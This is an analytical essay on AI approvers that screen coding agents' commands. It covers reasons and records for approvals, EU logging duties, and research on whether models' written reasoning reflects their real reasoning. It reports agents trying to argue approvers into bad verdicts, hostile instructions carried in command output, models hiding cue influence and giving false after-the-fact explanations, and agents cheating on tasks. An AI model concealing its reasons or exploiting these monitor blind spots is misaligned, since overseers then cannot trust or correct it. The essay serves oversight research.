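The 17% figure is the most worrying and the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so by a standard statistical estimate the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 90.3%, because the two companies used different test cases.

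Judging roughly from these rates, more than nine in ten approvals had no written reason. If practically all of the 10,000 staff actions were harmless, the first stage allowed about 9,150 of them with one token. The second stage allowed about 810 more after writing out its reasoning and blocked about 40. If one of these unexplained approvals turns out to have been harmful, an investigator will find the command and the verdict but no record of why the action was allowed.

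Harmful approvals are probably more likely to have written reasoning behind them than approvals in general. The second stage sees only what the first has flagged, so the gap between the last two columns represents dangerous actions that the second stage approved after writing out its reasoning. On these figures, only 30% to 40% of the misses would have no written reasoning. For the rest, the reasoning would be available if somebody had kept it. Anthropic describes sending the reason back to the agent when the approver blocks an action, but describes nothing similar for approvals.

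Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built a similar approver. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the approver blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and returns an explanation with each block. Giving reasons mainly for blocks is understandable, because the agent needs to know what to try next, but it leaves the least complete record for approvals, the decisions that let harm happen.

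### When doing nothing needs no defence

American courts also treat an agency's decision to act differently from its decision not to act. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection had petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They said that states were using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved, probably with untrained staff, and that the deaths might be neither quick nor painless. They asked for warning labels, seizures of the drugs and prosecutions. The FDA refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction, and added that even if it did, it would have used its discretion not to act, since it generally acted only against serious dangers to public health or blatant fraud.

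An appeals court found the refusal irrational, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency has to weigh each violation against its other priorities and its limited staff, which it understands better than a judge does. An agency that declines to act generally isn't using coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, and its decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges. Inaction, unlike action, may also give a court nothing definite to examine. The presumption no longer holds if Congress has set guidelines for when the agency must act.

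An approver that lets a command through could claim the same protection, on the grounds that it only declined to intervene. The number of decisions supports the claim. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, noted that hundreds of agencies make isolated decisions of this kind every day, and thought Congress could hardly want judges to review them all. Rehnquist's own reasons apply much less well to the approver. It has already examined the command, so it isn't rationing inspectors. A command that runs leaves something definite to examine, in this case the missing branches. It can also destroy the work of people who took no part in the conversation.

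In *Chaney*, Rehnquist distinguished the Overton Park highway case because it concerned "an affirmative act of approval" under a statute with clear guidelines. A command that can't run until the approver allows it, under a written policy, looks much more like the highway approval than the FDA's refusal to act in *Chaney*. The 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed are closer to the FDA's refusal.

The line between acting and not acting is unstable. Goldberg (2017) argues that the distinction lets courts bend the definitions, perhaps to reach the results they prefer, and distracts them from the interests at stake. Software shows how easily the definitions can change. Claude Code's first stage approves an action by answering "no" when asked whether to block it. An engineer could easily reverse the question, and every failure to intervene would become an act of approval without anything else changing.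 It makes more sense to ask who gets hurt if the verdict is wrong.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed only with the result in *Chaney*. He thought courts should be able to review refusals to enforce, with deference to the agency. He also pointed out that an agency must generally give its grounds when it denies a written request, and that the FDA's letter to the prisoners was enough to uphold its decision. So even in the leading case on unreviewable inaction, the people affected had received a reason. An engineer whose branch is deleted after an AI approves the action has made no request and receives no explanation.

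### Whether approvals should carry reasons

The main argument for recording reasons for approvals is that wrong approvals tend to be harder to notice than wrong blocks. The agent or user is there to notice a wrong block, and Anthropic says it usually leads to only a single retry. Someone else may discover a wrong approval weeks later, after the damage is done. A reason written at the time would at least show an investigator whether the approver mentioned the danger and discounted it or never mentioned it. The fix depends on which happened, because the first suggests a badly worded policy and the second a gap in what the model detects.

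In Anthropic's test, about 8.5% of harmless actions reached the stage that reasons, so reasoning about all of them would mean writing roughly twelve times as much and delaying every command. Most of that writing would be worthless, such as a paragraph on why an agent may run the project's own tests, and it would make the few paragraphs worth reading hard to find. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The two stages together missed more dangerous actions than the first stage alone, though this may be partly because the second stage had a different instruction.

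An engineer can partly make up for a missing reason by rerunning a stored approval with facts changed. This seems the best argument against demanding a reason every time. Rerunning works only if the operator has kept everything needed for it, including access to a model that the vendor may since have withdrawn. It also doesn't help affected people who have no access to the system.

The sensible compromise is to record every decision the approver makes, but to require a written reason only where a mistake would be hard to undo or would harm someone other than the person asking. This requirement should cover approvals as well as blocks, because either can be the more harmful mistake. Refusing a benefit can leave a family without rent money, but in a clinical trial, wrongly enrolling a patient may be far worse than wrongly turning one away.

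### Choosing between no reason, a rule number and a full reason

An operator can sort decisions by working through these steps in order and stopping at the first that applies:

1. If a law or contract entitles someone to a reason, write a full one.
2. If a fixed rule settled the matter without any judgment, record the rule's number and version. Somebody should justify the rule once, when they write it. OpenAI does this for its pre-set permissions. One of them lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub, with a one-line note that the access is read-only.
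3. If the approver used judgment and blocked the request, write a full reason.
4. If the approver used judgment and allowed the request, write no reason as long as the person asking could easily undo the result and would be the only one to suffer from a mistake. Otherwise, write a full reason, and write it before the verdict.

Citing a rule's number is enough only when applying the rule takes no judgment, as with "Never contact this website." It isn't enough for "Block irreversible loss," because someone has to decide whether a given deletion is irreversible, and the number alone would leave that judgment out of the record.

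An approver that decides for itself when a reason is needed must first detect the danger, so a one-token filter that misses a danger will also miss the need for a reason. Ordinary program code should therefore decide which actions need a reason, using a list of action types such as deleting anything on a shared server, sending data outside the company, changing permissions or spending money. Such lists always have gaps, as Anthropic concedes about one of its own, so an unfamiliar type of action should require a full reason by default.

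| Decision | Who suffers if it is wrong | Can they undo it? | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the project's files | Hardly anyone | Nothing to undo | Rule number |
| Agent runs the project's tests | The user | Easily | No reason |
| Agent deletes shared branches | The whole team | Perhaps not | Full reason, whichever way it goes |
| Office grants a payment under a fixed income limit | The public, or the recipient if the office reclaims the money | Partly | Rule number and the income figure used |
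| Office refuses a payment | The applicant | Late money may come too late | Full reason |
| Trial accepts a patient | The patient | Often not | Full reason |

### What the decision record holds

A decision record is what the operator stores at the time of a decision so that someone who wasn't there can reconstruct and test it. It needs to include the exact action, the policy, what the approver saw, the model version, the verdict, the stated reason, the time, and whether the approver wrote the reason or the verdict first.

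The record should contain the literal command, because a description may be wrong. The rationale in Vaughan's sample record describes the blocked command as one that "attempts to modify /etc/passwd", the file that lists a Linux machine's users. The command stored beside it adds a user to the administrators' group, but Linux normally keeps group membership in a different file. The sample is only an illustration, and the concern about someone gaining extra powers is sound. But a reader can spot the mistake only because the record includes the command.

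The record also needs the policy text that was in force, not just the policy's name, because "Rule 7" may have different wording in March and June. OpenAI lets companies replace part of the reviewer's policy and lets individual users add their own, and Anthropic lets users edit what its approver trusts, blocks and exempts.

"What the approver saw" means the text that reached the model, which may be much less than the full conversation. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the March 2026 code change that introduced the Codex reviewer, shortened long messages. If the user's messages totaled more than about 10,000 tokens, it left out the whole conversation. Someone who later read the full conversation would assume that the approver had taken account of instructions it never received. Cursor's approver can open files before deciding, so its record would also need the contents of those files at the time.

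The same code used GPT-5.4 if it was available and otherwise used the model running in the user's session, so two reviews on the same afternoon could come from different models. It also treated a review that timed out as a denial with a risk score of 100 out of 100, so a count of high-risk denials would have included timeouts. OpenAI now reports timeouts separately. A record should identify the model that answered and have a separate entry for "no decision".

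Finally, the record should show where each part came in the sequence, including any hidden reasoning, because a reason can only influence what comes after it. The order isn't always obvious. In *Add guardian approval MVP*, whose code OpenAI has since changed, the reviewer gave a risk level and a score before its rationale, and the software approved any score below 80, so the number that settled the verdict came before the explanation. That doesn't prove the explanation was an afterthought, since a reasoning model such as GPT-5.4 can work through a problem in hidden text before it begins its answer.

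For the blocked deletion, a record based on Anthropic's design might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact action | `git push origin --delete old/search-page old/production-test` |
| Policy | Team policy, version 14, full text attached. Relevant rule: block irreversible deletion of shared work unless the user asked for it |
| What the approver saw | The user's message, "clean up old branches", and the agent's commands to list and delete remote branches. No command output and no messages from the agent |
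| Model version | Exact model identifier, instructions and settings, for both stages |
| Verdict | First stage: flag. Second stage: block |
| Stated reason | "The request is vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only local branches." Sent to the agent |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:02:07 UTC |
| Order | One-token flag, written reasoning, verdict, stated reason |

This record can expose some false reasons before anyone runs a test. Suppose the approver had written that the branches belonged to another engineer. The third row shows it had no information about who owned them, so the statement would have been a guess. The first row preserves the word "production", which an investigator would want to remove in a rerun. The last row shows that the reasoning came before the verdict and the stated reason came after.

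### The European logging duty

European law will soon require some records of this kind. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, as quoted in *EU AI Act August 2026*, a guide by the vendor AgenticRail. MCP Blog (2026) sorts these events into three groups: those that reveal a risk or a substantial modification, those the provider needs to monitor the product after its sale, and those the user needs to monitor its operation. The logs must be kept for at least six months.

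The duty has not started yet, because an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for systems that count as high-risk because of their use now begin on 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives recruitment, credit checks and education as examples. For high-risk AI built into other regulated products, the obligations begin on 2 August 2028. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and Article 12 is in Section 2. An AI approver that decides on loans clearly counts as high-risk, but one that checks a programmer's commands probably does not.

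Article 12 concerns events and doesn't list a stated reason among them. A lender could log every application, score and refusal for six months and still be unable to show why the system refused anyone. AgenticRail argues that a log of what happened can't establish why the software permitted it, and recommends a signed record before each action. That goes further than the Article's wording, but it is good engineering advice. The six-month minimum may cause more immediate trouble. Vaughan says OpenAI keeps the compliance logs it offers Codex customers for 30 days, so a company that must retain logs for longer would have to keep its own copies.

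### Whether the approver should read the agent's case

A coding agent can usually explain why its command is safe, and an approver could take that explanation into account. Both companies withhold the agent's private reasoning from the approver, but they disagree about what else the approver should see. The Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages, its command output, and its written justification for the request. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* kept that justification as part of the description of the action. The reviewer's original instructions told it to treat all of this as untrusted evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and all command output, leaving only the user's messages and the bare commands.

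Anthropic's main argument for withholding the agent's messages from the approver is that the agent could talk it into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. The company withholds command output for a different reason, because it can carry hostile instructions from files and web pages. When Anthropic added both, the approver got worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's framing. Showing only the commands, without even the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the approver blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

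The drawback is that the approver can't check where information came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Suppose that, in the case of the blocked deletion, the agent had first confirmed that both branches were already part of the main project, so deleting them would lose no work. Anthropic's approver would see the command that checked this but not the result, so it would still block the deletion as irreversible. That reason could be the actual cause of the verdict and still be mistaken.

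Withholding a software agent's argument from the approver seems right, because the agent is under pressure to finish its task. Trębacz and colleagues give that pressure as their reason for having a separate reviewer. Withholding the facts is harder to defend. An approver can sometimes look them up, as the Codex and Cursor approvers may, but this takes time and exposes it to whatever the files contain. The operator should also record the agent's justification, with a note that the approver never saw it, so that a person reviewing the case later can weigh it.

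None of this applies to people. Someone applying for a benefit also wants a particular outcome, but they may be the only source of the decisive fact, such as a job that ended last week. An approver that ignored applicants' explanations to avoid being persuaded would decide their cases without hearing them.

### Raw reasoning or a short rationale

The operator also has to decide whether to store the model's raw chain of thought or only the short rationale it gives the user, though some operators don't have this choice. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for connecting programs to Codex, describes separate fields for reasoning summaries and raw reasoning text, and the raw text arrives only if the model supports it.

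The raw text is valuable because the model produced it while reaching the verdict, whereas the rationale may be a tidier account written for a reader. If the rationale cites irreversibility but the raw text repeatedly mentions "production", an investigator has a lead that they would have missed by reading the rationale alone. However, raw reasoning can repeat source code, passwords or a patient's medical history. OpenAI advises companies not to log even users' prompts unless their policy explicitly permits it, and the same caution applies to raw reasoning. Raw reasoning is also easy to misread. A model may raise a suspicion and drop it two lines later, and a hostile reader can quote the suspicion without mentioning that the model dropped it.

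A workable arrangement is to keep the rationale whenever the approver writes one, and to also keep the raw text for blocks and for approvals that need a full reason. The operator would keep the raw text locked while someone can still challenge the decision, and open it only for a challenge, an incident or an audit. This is a much lower bar than American courts set for questioning an official, but opening a stored file intrudes on nobody. Deleted text would be hard to recover, since a rerun may reach the same verdict through different reasoning.

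## What experiments show about whether a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning

An approver's chain of thought is worth keeping only if it influenced the verdict. Researchers have tested this since 2023, mostly on exam questions and puzzles rather than approvals. They have found that models often rely on what they write but also often omit things that changed the answer. How well the text reflects a model's real reasoning depends largely on whether the model has to write anything down to reach its answer, and an approver ruling on a single command may not have to.

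### What faithfulness requires

Plausible reasoning may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what determined the output. When the approver writes that deleting the branches can't be undone, that reason is faithful only if irreversibility helped cause its decision.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four requirements, which are easy to apply to the blocked deletion:

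- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If someone could change "can't be undone" to "can be undone" and the approver would still block, that step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the verdict depends on the reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning covers up.
- Completeness: the reasoning leaves out no critical factor, such as the word "production" in a branch's name. It doesn't have to describe every internal computation.
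- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards, such as logic or the law.

Barez and colleagues include soundness among the necessary conditions but also concede that a model may reason badly. A reviewer of approvals should probably judge soundness separately from faithfulness. If an approver blocks a command because of a branch's name and writes exactly that, its explanation is faithful even though the reason is bad.

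### Planting a cue

One way to catch unfaithful reasoning is to add something to the input that shouldn't matter, check whether it changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. An engineer could take commands that an approver normally allows and add the line "my manager expects you to block this". If the approver starts blocking them and its reasoning mentions only irreversibility, the reasoning has left out the line that changed the decision.

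Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put worked examples before multiple-choice questions and ordered the options so that the right answer in every example had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Like the shoppers who favoured the right-most stockings, the models gave other reasons for their choices, and argued in detail for wrong answers.

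*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested newer models that reason at length before answering, using a blunter cue in the prompt, such as the hint "the answer is C". The models usually gave the hinted answer, often when they would have chosen differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

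In one case, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced a hint's effect inside a model. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a derivation that appeared to reach 4 naturally. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The written reasoning was a rationalization even though it came before the answer. An approver that reasons before giving its verdict could do the same if something in the prompt suggests which verdict people expect.

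*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, argues that a chain of thought can still be faithful when it doesn't mention the cue. A cue might change which considerations a model writes down, and those might then produce the answer. In cases that fail the cue test, the reply replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was relying on what it had written. Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. Even if the written reasoning helped produce the verdict, the omission matters to a person disputing it, because they will argue against the stated considerations and never learn about the cue.

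Which text the reviewer reads also matters. A reasoning model usually writes a long chain of thought and then a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run). In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither, and in 0.5% only in the answer. An operator who stored only the answer would have had no acknowledgment of the hint about two times in three, compared with about one in eight for an operator who stored only the chain of thought. This is the best evidence for keeping the raw reasoning. These models acknowledged hints far more often than the two that Chen and colleagues tested, but both the models and the hints differ, so this isn't clear evidence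 of progress.

### Where the cue comes from

An approver may find a cue in the user's message or in a file that it opens. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether the cue's location affects what a model writes. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the person asking is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It is either a plain summary of the person's views or raw material from which the model has to infer them.

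In one experiment, 15 open-weight models answered 5,000 prompts that contained a cue about the person's preference and 100 that did not. The experiment measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, among answers that followed the preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message with identical wording. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

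Gema and colleagues measured what models wrote in their reasoning, not what caused their answers, and some answers may have matched the preference by chance. They reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without any cue. They also relied on another AI model to judge the transcripts. A second AI judge found recorded decisions more often in every model's reasoning, but the main pattern held.

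This is a further risk for approvers that can open files, such as those in Codex and Cursor. If approvals work like these opinion questions, a remark in a file is more likely than a user's instruction to sway the verdict without appearing in the reasoning. A reviewer could then find the remark only in the stored record of what the approver saw.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers can also keep the input fixed and change the written reasoning. They could stop the approver halfway through its chain of thought and ask for a verdict, or change "the user never mentioned the server" to "the user mentioned the server" and let it continue. If the verdict never changes, the written reasoning contributed little to it.

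In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended on its written reasoning, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the middle of its reasoning, the model continued from the altered figure, got 6%, which was not among the options, and switched its answer to 4.67%. On this question, at least, the answer depended on the written steps.

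How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the question. With easy school science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, and its reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. With algebra problems, reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43% and changed the answer more than 60% of the time. But the model didn't always rely on reasoning in proportion to how much it helped. On a set of logic questions, reasoning barely improved the score, yet the model relied on it more than it did for any other set except algebra.

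Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could already answer confidently without reasoning. Tests on addition problems supported this, since reasoning made less difference when the sums were easier or the model was larger. They suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters, but an operator who does this may end up with an approver that misses more of the dangerous commands.

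Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helped in ways unrelated to its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the model wasn't simply using the extra computing time. Having another model reword the reasoning did almost no harm, so the phrasing wasn't carrying hidden information. However, no one could observe the model's real process independently. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning written after an answer was inevitable can still correctly describe how the model reached it. That might be true of an approver whose verdict stays the same wherever its reasoning is cut short, and this test can't show whether it is.

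#### The point of commitment

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn, asked for the answer and recorded the model's confidence. Confidence usually rose suddenly rather than gradually. For gpt-oss-20b, the model they studied most closely, the largest jump on a set of maths problems was typically 4.6 times the next largest. A single sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one.

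Where that sentence appeared depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models then kept writing, often expressing doubt and rechecking without changing the outcome.

To confirm this, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on harder maths problems:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged when the alterations came before commitment | Answer unchanged when they came after |
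|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The paper calls the later text "epiphenomenal", a by-product with no influence. That seems too strong, since altering half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because when the researchers altered the early text, they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to correct the error.

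The warning still matters to anyone reading an approver's reasoning. A sentence such as "Wait, could the user have meant only the local branches?" looks like careful thought, but the approver may have reached its verdict several sentences earlier. Checking this requires rerunning the approver with its reasoning cut off at different points.

Scalena and colleagues wanted to study reasoning that helped, so they left out every case that the model got right without reasoning. That rule would exclude many approvals. When Anthropic's approver clears a command at its first stage, it writes no reasoning, so there is no text to search for the point where it committed to a decision. If an operator asked for a chain of thought on such a command, the model might commit to a decision before writing its first sentence.

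### Reasoning that changes the answer and then disappears

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasoning instead of removing it. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Einstein almost always appeared. Then they placed a sentence at the start of the model's chain of thought telling it to leave Einstein out. The reason given was either absurd (Einstein was human and the writer hated humans) or mild (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They did this with 50 lists, 100 times for each model and type of reason.

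| Model | Item on the list, nothing inserted | After the absurd reason | After the mild reason | Acknowledged the absurd reason | Acknowledged the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentence reduced how often the item appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points, so these models do use what is in their chain of thought. When asked why they left the item out, they mostly gave explanations other than the inserted sentence. One was that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention.

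The acknowledgment rates may be somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues analysed follow-up answers from all 30,000 runs with an inserted sentence, including those in which the item stayed on the list and there was nothing to acknowledge. This affects DeepSeek-R1 most, but it can't explain the 1% for Qwen3-8B.

Hao and colleagues say the models concealed the influence, and report that internal patterns linked to deception and flattery were active while they did so. This correlation doesn't establish that the models intended to deceive. The set-up resembles the choice-blindness experiments, in which people sincerely defended a choice that an experimenter had switched. But a model's later explanation can clearly be false even when its own earlier reasoning contains the true one.

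The chain of thought stored when an approver made its decision is better evidence of its reasons than any explanation it gives later. If a supervisor asks the next day why it blocked the deletion, it will probably give a respectable reason, which may not be the real one. The models in these experiments were least forthcoming when the real reason was embarrassing.

### Reading the decision before the reasoning

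In all these tests, researchers infer what happens inside a model from its inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look more directly. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple statistical formula, called a probe, to predict the model's behavior from these numbers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small open-weight models that had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. This yes-or-no choice about an action is closer to an approver's work than the tasks in most of the other experiments. The researchers trained probes to predict the choice from the model's activations just before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. A probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random "call" case above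 a random "no call" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored above 0.9 on both models and both sets of test questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then pushed the activations towards one decision or the other. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction. A similar push derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

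In one example, a user asked a model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without intervention, the model replied that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was the volume control, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. For one model on one set of questions, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 decisions that the push had turned into tool calls. In 53 of them, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes in its reasoning to support the call. In the other 5, it noticed an obstacle and dismissed it.

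There are three reasons not to read too much into this. A probe can detect a strong leaning that reasoning could still overturn, and in up to a fifth of cases the later prediction differed from the earlier one. Many of the choices may also have been obvious from the request, as when somebody asks about the weather and a weather tool is available. Finally, the researchers kept up the push while the model was reasoning, so the push could have affected the choice through the reasoning as well as before it.

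In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that could act or abstain seems to have decided much later. Probes scored only 0.64 to 0.68 up to three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone, and then 0.976 at the end. Some of that late signal may reflect the next word rather than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain what is needed to produce it. In its tests, a probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its conclusion, but reached 0.857 one token before. This objection applies less to the early readings by Esakkiraja and colleagues, because the models usually wrote hundreds of tokens between the reading and the action.

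Other work on models' internals suggests that overlap between the concepts active with and without written reasoning isn't enough to show that the written reasoning is the real reasoning. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five small models answering directly with the same models answering after reasoning. Removing the internal "concepts" active both times made the answer less probable, so those concepts contributed to the answer, but a case study showed that the written reasoning didn't always mention them. The amount of overlap also didn't reliably predict how much the shared concepts mattered.

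Whether a model reaches its verdict before writing its reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task, so an operator can't assume either answer for a particular approver. The operator could train a probe to find out, but that requires access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't give to customers of closed models.

### Predicting the next decision

A more hopeful line of research tests whether an explanation helps readers predict what the model will do in other cases. If an approver says it blocked the deletion because the branches were shared, a reader would expect it to allow the deletion of a local branch. If readers with the explanation predict better than readers without it, the explanation contains information about how the approver decides. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) presents an early version of this test and stresses that people need explanations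 to understand how a model behaves.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one judgment helps predict its judgment on a similar case. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models used lists of facts to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, which usually differed in one or two facts, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

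The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them, the score would be 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations improved accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. The people Morris and colleagues studied had a similar advantage over observers.

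Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so a reader who trusted the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would continue.

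Unlike that example, the wider pattern mostly doesn't suggest concealed bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

Of these tests, this one fits approvers best because it uses yes-or-no decisions about listed facts and doesn't require access to a model's hidden reasoning. Its weakness is that an explanation can help readers predict a model's decisions without being true of the case it explains. If an approver generally follows its policy and quotes that policy every time, readers could predict most of its verdicts, even if a branch's name had caused this block. A modest average gain also doesn't show whether one refused applicant's explanation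 was among the misleading ones. The flip test comes closer to showing this because it changes the facts of that person's case.

### Explanation or evidence

Barez and colleagues conclude that chain of thought alone doesn't explain a model's decisions. Besides the planted cues, they cite models that make an error in their reasoning and then continue with the correct value without mentioning the correction. They also cite a model that added 36 and 59 partly by something like looking up a stored pattern. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

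Barez and colleagues worry most about people who build on chains of thought. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a real account of the model's computation. The researchers consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but they want separate evidence of faithfulness before anyone relies on one as an explanation.

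The more optimistic researchers mostly defend a claim about monitorability, which is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can detect or predict what the model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls the readable reasoning of current models a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Monitoring doesn't require a complete explanation, because a monitor looking for sabotage needs only one revealing sentence somewhere in thousands of words.

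Their main argument is that some tasks require written reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more steps than that allows, the model has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and most current models keep them in the text. The answer to such a task therefore depends on the written reasoning. This fits Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, where the model needed its reasoning and relied on it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), which proposes measures that AI companies should publish, makes this necessity the first condition for monitoring to work. It also reports OpenAI's view that such monitoring, if it had been running, would probably have caught unsanctioned activity by the company's agents in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

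Guan and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests for monitorability. In one kind, they change something in the model's surroundings, and a monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. In another, the model solves problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In a third, the monitor predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that a model of a different design wrote less than the ordinary Gemma on every test and was about as easy to monitor.

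The two sides disagree mainly about what the written reasoning is for, and less about the evidence. Someone watching a coding agent through a long task can benefit from imperfect clues, and the agent needs to write out intermediate steps to do the task. Someone judging the stated reason for one verdict needs the actual reason, and often can't assume that the model had to write out its reasoning to reach that verdict. A capable model may not need intermediate steps to recognize that a command deletes shared branches. Barez and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about short approvals, and an operator should treat the written reasoning as a possible explanation until a test supports it.

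An operator can also design the system so that the verdict depends on what the model writes. Lanham and colleagues describe work by Lyu and colleagues (2023), who had a model write a small program and let a computer run it to get the answer. An approver could likewise answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the branches are shared, whether anyone can restore them and whether the user asked for their deletion, and ordinary code could then apply the policy to those answers to produce the verdict. The model might still lean towards answers that lead to the verdict it already favoured, but each answer would be a short factual statement that somebody can check.

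### The fall in monitorability in 2026

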